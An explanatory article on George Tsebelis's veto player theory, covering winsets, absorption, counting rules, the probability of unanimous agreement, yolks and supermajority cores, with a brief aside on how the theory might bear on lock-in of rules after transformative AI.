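# Veto player theory and the stability of the status quo

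## What a veto player is and how the model pictures policy

Veto player theory is a framework for explaining how easily a political system can change its policies. The political scientist George Tsebelis set it out in 1995, expanded it into a book in 2002, and has applied it to labour law, budgets, constitutional amendment and the European Union. A veto player is an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, the policy or rule in force until the required actors agree on another. A president who can refuse to sign a bill is an individual veto player, while a parliamentary chamber, which decides by majority vote, is a collective one. The theory mainly predicts that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, their policy positions are further apart, and they are more united internally.

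The theory also bears on what happens to existing rules when transformative AI arrives, a question Tsebelis did not take up. Holden Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), used that term for future AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Lock-in occurs when some feature of civilization becomes very hard to change for a very long time. If such AI arrives in a world where many actors can block collective decisions, the rules then in force may be locked in because nobody can assemble the agreement to replace them. Veto player theory helps identify which rules those would be, although extending it from legislatures to AI is an inference from the model.

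### The comparison problem

In the early 1990s political scientists mostly compared institutions in pairs: presidential systems with parliamentary ones, one chamber with two, two parties with many. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, objected that real countries combine these features, and that the pairwise debates offered no way to compare the combinations. Britain and the United States, which English-speaking authors often compare, differ in regime type, effective number of chambers, party discipline, bureaucracy and the power of their courts, so comparing these two countries alone cannot show which difference matters. The same problem arises in explaining the collapse of democracy in Chile, which Juan Linz blamed on the presidential system and Donald Horowitz on the plurality rule for electing presidents. Studying only presidential systems would not settle the matter,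 because most of the cases are in Latin America, where the countries have a great deal else in common.

Tsebelis placed every political system on one scale, its capacity to change policy, and called the lack of that capacity policy stability. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) used four countries to show that this scale groups countries differently from the older categories. By regime type, the United States is presidential and stands apart from Britain, Italy and Greece. By party system, Britain and the United States belong together, as do Italy and Greece. By number of veto players, the United States belongs with Italy because both have many, and Britain belongs with Greece because each has one. Tsebelis therefore predicted that large policy changes will be hard in the United States and Italy and may be easy in Britain and Greece.

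The theory does not rank one constitution above another. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, a later restatement, Tsebelis (2000) remarked that people will like policy stability if, and only if, they like the status quo. He called this a tautology and was surprised by how often people ignored it.

### Institutional and partisan veto players

Tsebelis called veto players created by a constitution "institutional" veto players. The idea is much older than the term. Montesquieu defended a separate chamber for the nobility because he thought nobles and people should each be able to check the other, and James Madison, in *Federalist* No. 51, wanted the parts of government to keep one another in their proper places. In the United States, the standard modern case, a bill needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, unless two thirds of each chamber override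 the president's veto.

An institution counts as a veto player only if it has a formal power to block legislation. The British House of Lords can delay a bill, but the House of Commons can overrule it, so Tsebelis treated Britain as a country with one chamber. Despite a reputation for strength, the French president is not a veto player for ordinary laws, because he cannot veto them. His strength comes from other powers, such as appointing governments and calling referendums.

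Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. Constitutions don't name them, but they acquire a veto because a government that overrides one of its members on something important risks losing that member. The leader of a Danish liberal party, quoted by Tsebelis, said of being in a coalition, "We could stop everything we did not like." When a single party governs Britain with a majority, it is the only veto player, while a two-party coalition has two. For most of the post-war period before 1995, coalitions of the small Free Democratic Party and one of the two large parties governed Germany, which made two veto players. More than half of all laws had come to require the consent of the Bundesrat, the upper chamber, so the number rose to three when the opposition controlled it. By number of veto players, a German coalition facing a hostile Bundesrat resembles the American system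 more than it resembles Britain, even though Germany and Britain are both parliamentary democracies.

Under a constitution, the agreement of all the institutional veto players is necessary and sufficient for a new law. The agreement of all the parties in a coalition is, strictly speaking, neither necessary nor sufficient. Italian governments could agree on a bill and then lose it in parliament because their own members voted against it in secret ballots. A coalition may also include parties whose votes it does not need. Five parties governed Italy in the 1980s, although two of them, the Christian Democrats and the Socialists, together held a majority of seats. Tsebelis counted all five as veto players, reasoning that a partner whom the others ignore can resign and force the formation of a new government. Other scholars have disputed that choice.

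Besides presidents, chambers and parties, courts, armies, central banks and powerful interest groups can all hold vetoes, at least on some subjects. After the French left won power in 1981, the Constitutional Council was the only veto player still acting for the defeated majority, and members of parliament began copying the wording of its past rulings into new laws to keep it from striking those laws down. Tsebelis left such actors out of his broad comparisons because they vary so much by issue and country, but he added that anyone studying a single case must identify all of them. Any attempt to apply the theory to AI is a single case in this sense, so it must consider more than parliaments and parties.

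### Policy as a point on a map

Tsebelis borrowed the spatial model of voting to show how vetoes limit change. Suppose a legislature has to set two budgets, one for defence and one for social security. Each combination is a point on a graph, with defence spending on the horizontal axis and social security spending on the vertical axis. Each actor has an ideal point, the combination it likes best, and prefers policies nearer to that point over those further away.

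If a circle centred on an actor's ideal point passes through the status quo, the actor prefers every point inside the circle to the status quo, rejects every point outside it, and is indifferent between the status quo and any other point on it. An actor with ideal point *a* therefore accepts a proposal *x* in place of the status quo *q* when |*x* − *a*| < |*q* − *a*|, where the bars stand for distance. This rests on the modest assumption that an actor with a veto uses it against policies that go against the actor's interests. Ganghof (2003) described this assumption as common to all veto player approaches.

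The winset of the status quo is the set of policies that every required actor prefers to it. When several actors must all agree, the winset is the area where their circles overlap. Suppose the status quo is 30 billion for defence and 30 billion for social security. Party A would like 30 for defence and 70 for social security, and party B would like the reverse. The status quo is 40 units from each party's ideal point. A compromise of 50 and 50 is only about 28 units from each, so both parties would accept it. All the policies that both would accept form a lens-shaped area stretching from the status quo to the point 70 and 70.

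Now a third party, C, must also agree, and it wants to spend only 20 on each. Every policy inside A's circle spends more than 30 on social security, and every policy inside B's circle spends more than 30 on defence, so any policy that both accept costs more than 60 in total. Every policy inside C's circle costs less than 60. The three circles therefore have no area in common, the winset is empty, and the status quo stays although all three parties dislike it.

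The result depends on the decision rule as well as on the parties' preferences. Suppose the same three parties sit in a parliament where any two of them make a majority. A and B can now adopt their compromise over C's objection. A and C could instead agree on 25 for defence and 33 for social security, and B and C on the reverse. The winset becomes three petals that meet at the status quo, as in the picture Tsebelis used to introduce the concept in 1995. No party is a veto player here, because the other two can form a majority without it, but the parliament as a whole is a single collective veto player. If the three form a coalition in which each must consent, there are three veto players and policy cannot change. Tsebelis made the same comparison with five equal parties, where a stable coalition of three has far less room to change policy than a parliament in which any three can combine.

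A related concept, the core, is the set of policies that cannot be replaced under the given rules and preferences. Tsebelis (2025) explained in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* that a policy belongs to the core when its winset is empty. If A, B and C must all agree, the core is the triangle with their ideal points at its corners, because any move from a point inside it takes at least one of them further from its ideal point. If any two can decide, there is no core, because some pair can always agree on a policy they both prefer to the current one. When a core exists, it is simpler to use than the winset because it can be drawn without knowing where the status quo lies. The core shifts when preferences change, so a policy that could not be replaced last year can become replaceable under the same rules.

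### What the picture leaves out

The circles are a simplification, because a party may care far more about one budget than the other, which would stretch its circle into another shape. Tsebelis accepted this but held that it complicates the drawing without changing the logic. The model also leaves out side payments, which matters more. A party might accept a worse defence budget in return for a promise on farm subsidies. Tsebelis did not deny that such trades happen, but he excluded them because almost any outcome could then be acceptable to somebody in some trade, and the model would no longer rule anything out.

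The model also leaves out bargaining, which an older theory partly addresses. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock drew a diagram of two people trading apples and coconuts, with a shaded area of exchanges that both prefer to what they already hold. That area is a winset, though they did not call it one. They argued that both traders gain from a deal in this area, but each wants the larger share, so each hides what he would accept and spends time and effort holding out. In a companion chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they turned this into a theory of voting rules. Requiring more people to agree protects each of them against decisions that would hurt him, but it also increases the time and effort needed to reach any decision. The increase is steep near unanimity, where every person can demand the whole gain in return for consenting.

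Michael Munger, reviewing *Veto Players* for the Independent Institute, complained that Tsebelis followed Buchanan and Tullock without citing them, though he admired how placing all the veto players in one space clarified the problem. Tsebelis himself wrote that most of the book's ideas were probably not original and that its value lay in the synthesis. The two theories describe different obstacles to change. In Tsebelis's model, change fails because no proposal satisfies everyone who must agree, whereas in Buchanan and Tullock's account it can fail even when such proposals exist, because the parties cannot settle on one. A winset therefore shows how far policy could change, and the actual change may be much smaller.

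### Why the size of the winset stands for stability

Tsebelis used the size of the winset as a proxy for policy stability. He did not try to predict the exact policy that would emerge, because voting models with two or more issues rarely have a stable equilibrium. He gave four reasons for using this proxy, each of which he considered sufficient. A larger winset contains more proposals that can defeat the status quo. It is also more likely to contain one that satisfies some outside constraint, such as a spending ceiling. If changing a policy is itself burdensome, the actors will not adopt one that is only slightly different, so a small winset leaves the status quo in place. Even if it is not, a small winset permits only small changes.

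The last reason needs some care because a long, thin winset can have a small area and still contain a policy some distance from the status quo. Size is a useful summary for comparing whole political systems, but for a single decision it is safer to look at where the winset lies and how far it extends.

The proxy also predicts stability better than it predicts change. Tsebelis, adapting a remark by the political scientist V. O. Key, noted that change cannot happen without the potential for it, but that the potential does not guarantee change. An empty winset means that the status quo survives as long as the rules and preferences stay the same, whereas a large one means only that the status quo could be replaced. A British government with a secure majority can rewrite a law within months, or leave it alone for decades because it is content with it.

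## How the number of veto players and the distance between them limit change

The winset is the overlap of several circles, one for each actor who must agree. Adding a veto player adds a circle, and a change in a veto player's views moves that player's circle. Most of the theory's predictions about number and distance follow from how these two changes affect the overlap.

### Adding a veto player

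Let P₁ be the set of policies that the first veto player prefers to the status quo, P₂ the set that the second prefers, and so on. With *n* veto players, the winset is the intersection of all *n* sets:

W(n) = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Adding another veto player changes the winset from W(n) to W(n) ∩ Pₙ₊₁. The new winset is a subset of the old one, because any policy in it has to satisfy the same *n* players and one more. Tsebelis stated this result in 1995 as Proposition 1: when more players have to agree, the winset does not grow, so policy stability does not fall.

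Proposition 1 is the most robust result in the theory because its proof doesn't depend on circular indifference curves, distances or the number of issues. But it only compares a group of veto players with the same group plus one more member, with everyone's preferences held fixed. The five parties that governed Italy in the 1980s were not the British governing party plus four others, so the proposition does not by itself imply that Italian policy was more stable than British policy.

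The newcomer's consent must also be an extra requirement. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga (2009), in *Veto players in presidential regimes*, distinguished veto players, whose approval is necessary but not sufficient, from decisive players, whose approval is sufficient but not necessary. A president who can legislate by decree is decisive. The policies that such a president prefers to the status quo join the winset whether or not anyone else likes them:

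W = D ∪ (P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ)

Here D is the decisive player's own set. Adding an actor who can act alone can therefore make change easier. Some presidents can both block change and act alone, and counting them simply as one more veto player gets the direction of their influence wrong.

In an example from the same article, three parties keep their positions and only their seats change. When the parties have nearly equal seats and any two can pass a law, the winset covers 2.5% of the policy space. If party A grows to exactly half the seats, B and C can no longer legislate without it, and the winset shrinks to 1.6%. At 60% of the seats, A no longer needs either of them, and the winset grows to 13.6%.

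### Veto players who make no difference

Proposition 1 allows for a new veto player who leaves policy stability unchanged. Tsebelis showed that this happens when the new player's ideal point lies inside the convex hull of the existing players' ideal points, and he called it absorption. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, a line segment for two points and usually a triangle for three. With circular preferences, it is also the core when everyone must agree, which economists call the Pareto set.

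Tsebelis proved this by contradiction. Suppose every existing veto player prefers some policy *x* to the status quo *q*, while the newcomer prefers *q*. Draw a line from *q* to *x* and cut it at its midpoint with a perpendicular line. (With three issues the cut is a plane, and with more it is the equivalent of a plane.) Everyone is nearer to the policy on their own side of the cut. Since players prefer the nearer policy, the existing players are all on *x*'s side and the newcomer is on *q*'s. The existing players' convex hull is also entirely on *x*'s side, because a shape stretched between points on one side of a straight cut cannot cross it. The newcomer is therefore outside the hull. It follows that a newcomer inside the hull must accept everything the others accept.

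The same argument is useful in algebra. Measure all positions from the status quo, so that *q* is the zero point. An actor with ideal point *a* then accepts *x* when |*x* − *a*| < |*a*|. Squaring both sides and cancelling leaves

*a*·*x* > |*x*|²/2

where *a*·*x* is the dot product: multiply the two positions issue by issue and add up the results. If several ideal points satisfy this inequality, so does every weighted average of them, and the convex hull consists of exactly those averages.

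In the budget example, the status quo was 30 billion for defence and 30 for social security, party A wanted 30 and 70, and party B wanted 70 and 30. Giving a veto to a third party that wants 50 and 50 does not change the winset, because that party lies midway between A and B. Party C, which wanted 20 and 20, had the same formal power as this third party, but it lay off the line between A and B, and its veto emptied the winset.

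The inequality also covers a case that Tsebelis's rule leaves out. If it holds for a point in the hull, it holds for any point further out in the same direction from the status quo. A party that wants 90 and 90 is far from the line between A and B, but it accepts every increase those two can agree on because it wants even larger increases in the same direction. This holds only for the present status quo. If spending had already reached 80 and 80, A and B would want to cut both budgets and the third party would block the cuts. A party inside the hull makes no difference to which changes can pass, wherever the status quo is.

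Absorption is less robust than Proposition 1 because it requires every actor to weigh the issues equally, that is, to have circular preferences. A third party might have an ideal point of 40 for defence and 60 for social security, exactly on the line between A and B, but care only about defence. A and B would both accept 60 for defence and 50 for social security, but the third party would refuse because 60 is further from its preferred 40 than the present 30 is. Unequal weights leave Proposition 1 intact, but they allow a veto player in the middle to block a deal if it cares about different things from its neighbours. They can also make agreement easier. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, pointed out that even many veto players could easily agree if each cared about a different issue.

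### How to count

Tsebelis proposed a procedure for counting veto players that ends with absorption. The analyst first lists the institutions whose consent the constitution requires. If one of them has a stable majority, the analyst replaces it with the parties that make up that majority. The analyst then removes every player whom the others absorb.

France shows why the third step matters. An ordinance, a decree with the force of law, needs the president's signature, but an ordinary law can pass without the president's consent. The count for an ordinance therefore starts with parliament and the president, and the parties of the governing majority then replace parliament. A president from the same majority drops out in the third step, so it makes little political difference whether the government uses an ordinance or a law. During cohabitation, when the president comes from the opposing camp,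 he stays in the count. François Mitterrand, a Socialist president facing a right-wing majority, refused to sign the government's ordinances. The government removed him as a veto player by putting the same measures to parliament as ordinary bills.

The same steps give Germany two or three veto players. The two coalition parties replace the Bundestag, the lower house, and the Bundesrat counts as a third veto player unless they control it too.

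That count of three is hard to reconcile with the general absorption rule. Tsebelis placed the small Free Democratic Party between the two large parties. If all three stand on a single left–right line, then once both large parties have a veto they absorb the Free Democrats, so the count stays at two and only the distance between the unabsorbed players changes. In 1995 he used a narrower version of the rule, which removed only institutions with the same political composition, such as the two chambers of the Italian parliament. The later version, based on the convex hull, removes more players and can remove parties as well as institutions.

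The procedure also makes it tempting to treat members of one party as if they held the same position. In 1995 Tsebelis counted the Democratic House, the Democratic Senate and President Clinton as a single veto player, at least on some issues, and reported that deadlock had ended. Five years later he described the three as close together but not identical, and used the failure of Clinton's health care plan to show how a status quo can survive between them. The later description is more accurate, because absorption requires a position inside the hull, and belonging to the same party does not guarantee that.

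Ganghof raised a broader worry, that a researcher who may decide case by case whom to count can always save the theory. His example was Giuliano Bonoli's study of pension reform. The British government, supposedly a single veto player, made significant concessions on its original plan, and Bonoli explained them by splitting the executive into several players. The split may have been right, but Bonoli made it after the outcome was known. Fixed counting rules reduce this freedom but produce some crude classifications.

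### When some change can satisfy everyone

Individual veto players can agree on some change if, and only if, the status quo lies outside the convex hull of their ideal points.

By the inequality above, if everyone prefers *x*, then *a*·*x* is positive for every ideal point *a*, and so also for every weighted average of the ideal points. The product would be zero at the status quo, which is the zero point, so the status quo is outside the hull. Conversely, suppose the status quo is outside the hull, and let *p* be the point of the hull nearest to it. Every ideal point must satisfy *a*·*p* ≥ |*p*|², since otherwise the hull would contain a nearer point. This bound is twice the minimum in the inequality, so every veto player prefers *p* to the status quo. The proof therefore also gives a way to find an acceptable policy. With parties A and B, *p* is the compromise of 50 and 50.

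Once C has a veto, the status quo of 30 and 30 is inside the triangle of ideal points. It is a weighted average of the three positions, with weights of one sixth for A, one sixth for B and two thirds for C.

Tsebelis drew the United States as a triangle, with the House, the Senate and the president at the corners and the status quo inside. If each chamber had a single ideal point, no bill could pass. Small changes remain possible because the members of each chamber can form different majorities, and he thought this explained why Congress passed modest health legislation after the Clinton plan failed.

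The condition also limits how far an election can change policy. In an example from the 1995 article, one of three veto players moves a long way, but policy does not change because the status quo is still inside the triangle formed by the players' new positions. If a player on the other side of the status quo takes that seat instead, change becomes possible. Tsebelis noted that the first result holds only when there are two issues. With three or more, the triangle is a flat surface in a larger space, and the status quo will almost never lie exactly on it.

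### How often agreement is possible

If veto players' positions are random, a theorem in geometry shows how quickly the chance of agreement falls as their number grows. *A Problem in Geometric Probability* (Wendel 1962) gives the probability that the convex hull of a set of random points does not contain a given point. If the given point is the status quo and the random points are the veto players' ideal points, this is the probability that at least one change would suit every veto player.

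For *n* players and *d* issues, the chance is

2^−(n−1) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m*. It is enough that the players' ideal points lie in independent random directions, with each position as likely as its mirror image on the other side of the status quo. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, give a more general condition under which the points may even depend on one another: reflecting any selection of them through the centre must leave their joint distribution the same. They also require that no *d* of the directions line up in a degenerate way. How far the ideal points are from the status quo does not matter.

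With two issues, the formula reduces to *n*/2^(n−1). Each veto player has a dividing line through the status quo, at right angles to the direction he favours. He supports small moves to one side of it and opposes small moves to the other. The *n* lines cut the plane into 2*n* wedges, each with a different list of supporters and opponents. Reflecting a player's ideal point through the status quo leaves his line in place but swaps the moves he supports with those he opposes. There are 2^*n* equally likely ways to choose which players to reflect, and for each wedge exactly one of them makes every player a supporter. The chance that all players support some direction of change is therefore 2*n* out of 2^*n*, which is 6 out of 8 for three players and 20 out of 1,024 for ten.

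The table gives the chance that at least one change would suit everyone.

| Veto players | 1 issue | 2 issues | 3 issues | 5 issues | 10 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 6% | 31% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 1% | 50% |

More issues make change easier because they allow more kinds of package. With two issues, each of three veto players has a line dividing the changes they support from those they oppose. The three lines make six wedges, but there are eight possible lists of supporters and opponents, so no direction of change produces two of the lists. With a third issue, the lines become planes that cut the space into eight regions, one for each list, including the one where all three players approve. If there are at least as many issues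 as veto players, some package benefits every player, unless their positions line up exactly.

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) restates Wendel's formula as a coin-tossing problem, in which the chance of agreement equals the chance of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Each additional veto player adds a toss, and each additional issue allows one more head. This explains the two 50% entries at the lower right of the table. With twice as many players as issues, there are 2*d* − 1 tosses, and getting fewer than *d* heads is exactly as likely as getting *d* or more. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) identifies the same even-odds point, 2*d*, for symmetric distributions.

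The benefit of extra issues disappears if the players decide each one separately. Suppose that on every issue each player is equally likely to want more or less, independently of the other players and the other issues. A single budget can then change only if all the players want more or all want less. For ten players and five issues, the chance that this happens on at least one issue is about 1%, compared with 50% when they can negotiate over a package. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga made a similar point about the item veto, which lets a president accept some parts of a bill and reject others. This power makes bargains across issues harder, because the president can keep the gains and strike out the concessions.

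These percentages assume that veto players' positions are scattered at random around the status quo, which is unrealistic. If a policy has become bad for everyone in the same way, their ideal points all lie on one side of it, and any number of them can agree to change it. If the same actors recently negotiated the policy, it probably lies among their ideal points, and even three of them may be unable to agree on a change. Positions on different issues also tend to go together, as when a party's view on taxes predicts its view on welfare, so a long list of issues may behave like one or two. And the theorem only establishes that some change is acceptable to everyone, and that change may be very small. It is still useful because it shows that, without some shared grievance, unanimity quickly becomes rare when the players outnumber the issues by more than two to one.

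### Moving veto players apart

In Proposition 2, Tsebelis stated that the winset does not grow when veto players move further apart along the same line. If one veto player is at A and the other is at either B₁ or B₂, with B₁ on the line between A and B₂, then according to the proposition the winset of A and B₂ is contained in the winset of A and B₁.

His proof used the fact that any side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. The distance from B₂ to the status quo is less than the distance from B₂ to B₁ plus the distance from B₁ to the status quo. The circle around B₂ therefore reaches less far towards A than the circle around B₁, so its overlap with A's circle is shorter.

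Absorption gives a quicker proof, which covers the whole overlap and any number of issues. Since B₁ lies between A and B₂, those two absorb it, so the winset of A and B₂ is the same as the winset of all three. By Proposition 1, this winset is a subset of the winset of A and B₁.

A greater distance between veto players A and B reliably limits change only if B moves away from A along the same line. A veto player who is almost content with the status quo can block more change than one who wants to move far from it. Suppose A's ideal point is one unit from the status quo, and B wants to move a tenth as far in the same direction. The circle of points B prefers to the status quo lies inside A's circle and has 1% of its area, so B vetoes nearly everything A would like. Now replace B with a player who wants to move three units in that direction. The new player is more than twice as far from A as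 B was, yet blocks nothing A wants, and the winset grows a hundredfold.

In France, the number of veto players stayed the same after the left took power in 1981, but the distance between them grew. Tsebelis counts two veto players under the right before 1981 and two from 1981 to 1984, when the Socialists governed with the Communists. The two parties of the right were close together, but the Socialists and Communists were far apart and could not agree on an austerity programme. The Socialists had to part with the Communists to adopt one.

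### Two opponents and ten allies

The effect of disagreement is easiest to measure when both veto players are equally dissatisfied. Let two ideal points each be at distance 1 from the status quo, in directions separated by an angle *t*. Each player's circle has radius 1 and area π. The circles cross at the status quo and at one other point, and the lens between the crossings is the winset. Its area is

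π − *t* − sin *t*

with *t* in radians. The standard formula for the overlap of two equal circles gives this result once the distance between their centres is written as 2 sin(*t*/2). When the two players want the same thing, *t* is zero and the winset is a full circle. When they want exactly opposite things, *t* equals π and the winset is empty.

The winset has 39% of the area of one player's circle at an angle of 60 degrees, 18% at 90 degrees and 6% at 120 degrees. Parties A and B in the budget example are at 90 degrees, because one wants to raise only social security and the other only defence. A second veto player who doesn't object to the first one's project and only wants money for something else therefore shrinks the winset by more than four fifths.

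As the angle *t* grows, the winset's area shrinks faster than its reach. The far end of the lens is 2 cos(*t*/2) units from the status quo, which is 1.7 units at 60 degrees and 1 unit at 120 degrees. Even the narrow winset at 120 degrees therefore contains policies almost as far from the status quo as the players' own ideal points. Such players can still make a substantial change, but they have few proposals to choose from, because a change that large must go in almost exactly the right direction.

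Suppose ten veto players are each at distance 1 from the status quo, with all their directions within 60 degrees of each other and the outermost two exactly 60 degrees apart. The other eight lie slightly beyond the straight line joining the outermost two, so they block no change that those two both accept. The winset of all ten is therefore the winset of the outermost two, which is 39% of a circle. That is nearly seven times as large as the winset of two such players 120 degrees apart. Two directly opposed players would have no winset.

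A count of vetoes can therefore mislead, and researchers who use one need a reason to think that each additional veto matters. Ganghof criticised an influential index of constitutional structures on this ground. Evelyne Huber and her co-authors built the index in 1993 to explain differences between welfare states. It adds up veto points on a seven-point scale, as if the seventh had the same effect as the first. Under Wendel's formula, their effects would differ greatly even if positions were random, and absorption can eliminate either effect.

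Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga found a similar pattern when they simulated 5,000 political systems on a grid of 2,500 possible policies. Each system had two to ten parties, a single chamber of between 5 and 200 members, and a president who shared the position of one of the parties. Giving the president a veto had only a weak effect on the size of the winset, and the effect of most rules depended on the players' policy positions. The simulation shows what the theory's assumptions imply when many rules operate together, but it does not test the theory against real governments.

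An increase in the number of veto players in Japan may have altered policy much less than one would expect from the count alone. The Liberal Democratic Party controlled both chambers until July 1989, when it lost its majority in the upper chamber. To continue legislating, it allied with two parties whose positions were close to its own. Tsebelis recorded an increase from one veto player to three, but added that the three were congruent, his word for veto players with similar policy positions.

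## How unity inside a group and supermajority rules affect change

So far each veto player has been a single point on the map. That suits a president, but a chamber or a party is a group whose members disagree and decide by voting. Tsebelis called the similarity of the members' positions "cohesion". A more cohesive group makes policy more stable under simple majority rule, but makes change easier under a qualified majority rule, such as two thirds.

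### Different majorities in one chamber

On a single issue, a group that decides by simple majority behaves like one person. If an odd number of members are ordered from left to right by the policy they prefer, the median member has as many colleagues on one side as on the other. Miller (2014) shows in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that one policy then beats another exactly when it is closer to the median member's position. The other members' positions can spread out or converge without affecting the result, as long as the median stays the same.

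With two issues, there is usually no such member. In the budget example, when any two of the three parties make a majority, each pair would move policy in a different direction. The group therefore has no single position to draw a circle around.

The yolk is a substitute for that position. A median line divides the members so that no more than half of them lie on either side. Every direction on the map has such a line, and the lines rarely all cross at one point. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses all of them. *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* (2024) defines it for any number of issues as the smallest ball that intersects every median hyperplane, the equivalent of a median line when there are more than two issues. The centre of the yolk is the middle of the group, and its radius *r* measures how far the group is from having a true median.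 For parties A, B and C, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside their triangle. Its centre is at about 39 billion for each budget, and its radius is about 15 billion.

If the status quo is at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk, every policy that can defeat it by simple majority lies within

*d* + 2*r*

of that centre. A majority can carry policy across a median line, but no further than the mirror image of the status quo on the other side, because beyond that point at least half the members are closer to the status quo. If the line ran through the centre of the yolk, the mirror image would be exactly as far from the centre as the status quo is. The line can miss the centre by up to *r*, and moving a mirror by *r* moves the image by 2*r*. In the budget example *d* is about 13, so the limit is about 43, and the furthest tip of the winset, at 70 and 70, lies exactly on it.

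### Proposition 3

An individual at the centre of the yolk would accept only policies within distance *d*. Disagreement inside the group adds 2*r* to that distance. In his Proposition 3, Tsebelis concluded that as the yolks of collective veto players grow, the area that includes the winset grows and policy stability falls. Under simple majority, a divided chamber gives anyone who wants a change more possible majorities to try, although people tend to associate division with deadlock.

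The proposition gives a circle that contains the winset, but the winset need not grow when the circle does. Miller also derives an inner limit: any policy more than 2*r* closer to the centre of the yolk than the status quo is certain to defeat it. A larger yolk moves the outer limit outward and the inner limit inward, so the two limits together do not determine whether the winset grows.

For two issues and an odd number of members, however, the winset's area can be worked out exactly, and the result supports Tsebelis. In any direction, the winset reaches twice as far as the median line that crosses that direction at right angles, provided the line lies ahead of the status quo and not behind it. Adding up these reaches over all directions gives

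area = π*D*² + *K*

where *D* is the distance from the status quo to a central point known as the strong point, and *K* is the area of the strong point's own winset. (The strong point is an average of the members' ideal points, each weighted by the share of directions in which that member is the median.) If every member moves halfway towards the strong point, the median lines move halfway too, and *K* falls to a quarter of its former size while the first term stays the same. In the budget example the winset would shrink from about 980 square units to about 607. If the three parties agreed completely, it would be 483.

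How much this matters depends on the size of the yolk, which Tsebelis described as usually very small. Miller's survey of simulations supports this for large chambers whose members' positions are spread out at random. With several hundred members, the yolk's radius is about a quarter of that in most small groups, and the winset of a distant status quo is nearly circular.

Polarisation changes this. When Miller placed 218 members in one cluster and 217 in another, much like the two parties in the US House of Representatives, the yolk was far larger and lay against the inner edge of the majority's cluster instead of midway between the two. Moving a single member from the larger cluster to the smaller would shift the yolk to the other side. A chamber can be divided even when both its parties are highly cohesive, so the analyst has to decide whether to measure the cohesion of the chamber or of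 its parties. If a stable majority governs, Tsebelis's counting rules replace the chamber with the majority's parties, so their cohesion matters instead of the chamber's.

### Why simple majorities rarely settle on several issues

A policy is safe from every majority only if every median line passes through it. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, when the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal point, one voter's ideal point must be the policy itself and the other voters must form pairs on directly opposite sides of it. Almost any small change in someone's views breaks this pattern, so simple majority rule usually has no core when there are two or more issues.

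Richard McKelvey proved that if no policy is safe, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. The budget parties can reach a result they all regret in three successive votes. Suppose spending starts at 40 for defence and 40 for social security. A and B raise both to 58. A and C then replace that with 5 for defence and 70 for social security, and B and C replace this with 50 for defence and 5 for social security. Both parties in each majority prefer the new policy to the one it replaces, yet all three parties end up further from their ideal points than they were at the start. All three would now vote to return to 40 and 40, which would complete the cycle.

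Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem, often conflated with McKelvey's, concerns paths along which policy moves continuously instead of jumping. Miller points out that with two issues, a continuous path essentially cannot leave the area between the members' ideal points, because a majority stops supporting further movement once policy reaches its median line. Jumps can leave that area, but each takes policy at most 2*r* further from the centre. In a large chamber with a tiny yolk, moving policy far outwards would therefore take very many votes, with policy swinging back and forth across the map. McKelvey's theorem shows that such a route exists, but not that a legislature would follow it.

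Voting procedure can also keep the status quo stable when preferences alone would not. Miller's example, due to Kenneth Shepsle, is voting on one issue at a time. The three parties want defence budgets of 30, 70 and 20 and social security budgets of 70, 30 and 20, so the median for each is 30. The original status quo of 30 and 30 would therefore survive every vote on a single budget, even though a majority prefers 50 and 50.

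Even when simple majority rule has a core, a group may need more than one vote to reach it. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, studied groups with an even number of members, at least four, and a core consisting of one policy. That policy cannot defeat every alternative directly, but they proved that if members vote sincerely, some finite sequence of majority votes leads to it from any starting point.

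### Seven legislators in a line

Raising the required majority makes a core much more likely. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* illustrates this with seven legislators, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, who can amend a constitution only if five of them agree. The core runs from legislator 3 to legislator 5. If a provision lies between those two, legislators 1, 2 and 3 oppose any move to the right, and legislators 5, 6 and 7 oppose any move to the left, so either move gets at most four votes. If six votes are required, two opponents can block a change, and the core widens to the range from legislator 2 to legislator 6. Under simple majority, the core is just the position of legislator 4.

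Tsebelis then moves the legislators to the right. Legislators 1 and 2 keep their positions, 3 moves slightly, 4 moves further, and 5, 6 and 7 take positions that nobody held before. With five votes required, the new core starts at legislator 3's new position. A provision between 3's old and new positions will move to the new position, and every other provision in the old core stays. Four of the seven may now want a very different constitution, but they need legislator 3 for the fifth vote. With six votes required, they also need legislator 2, who has not moved, so nothing in the old core can change. Under simple majority, policy would have followed legislator 4 to the new position.

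The outcome depends on which legislators move. If legislators 2 and 3 had moved as far as 6 and 7 did, the same rules would have allowed a large amendment.

### Why unity now has the opposite effect

If the seven legislators move closer together, the gap between 3 and 5 narrows and the core shrinks, so policies that used to be stable can now be changed. Tsebelis called this kind of unity q-cohesion, where *q* is the number of votes required. He measured it by the distance from the centre of the yolk to the member whose vote completes the qualified majority. The winset grows as that distance shrinks.

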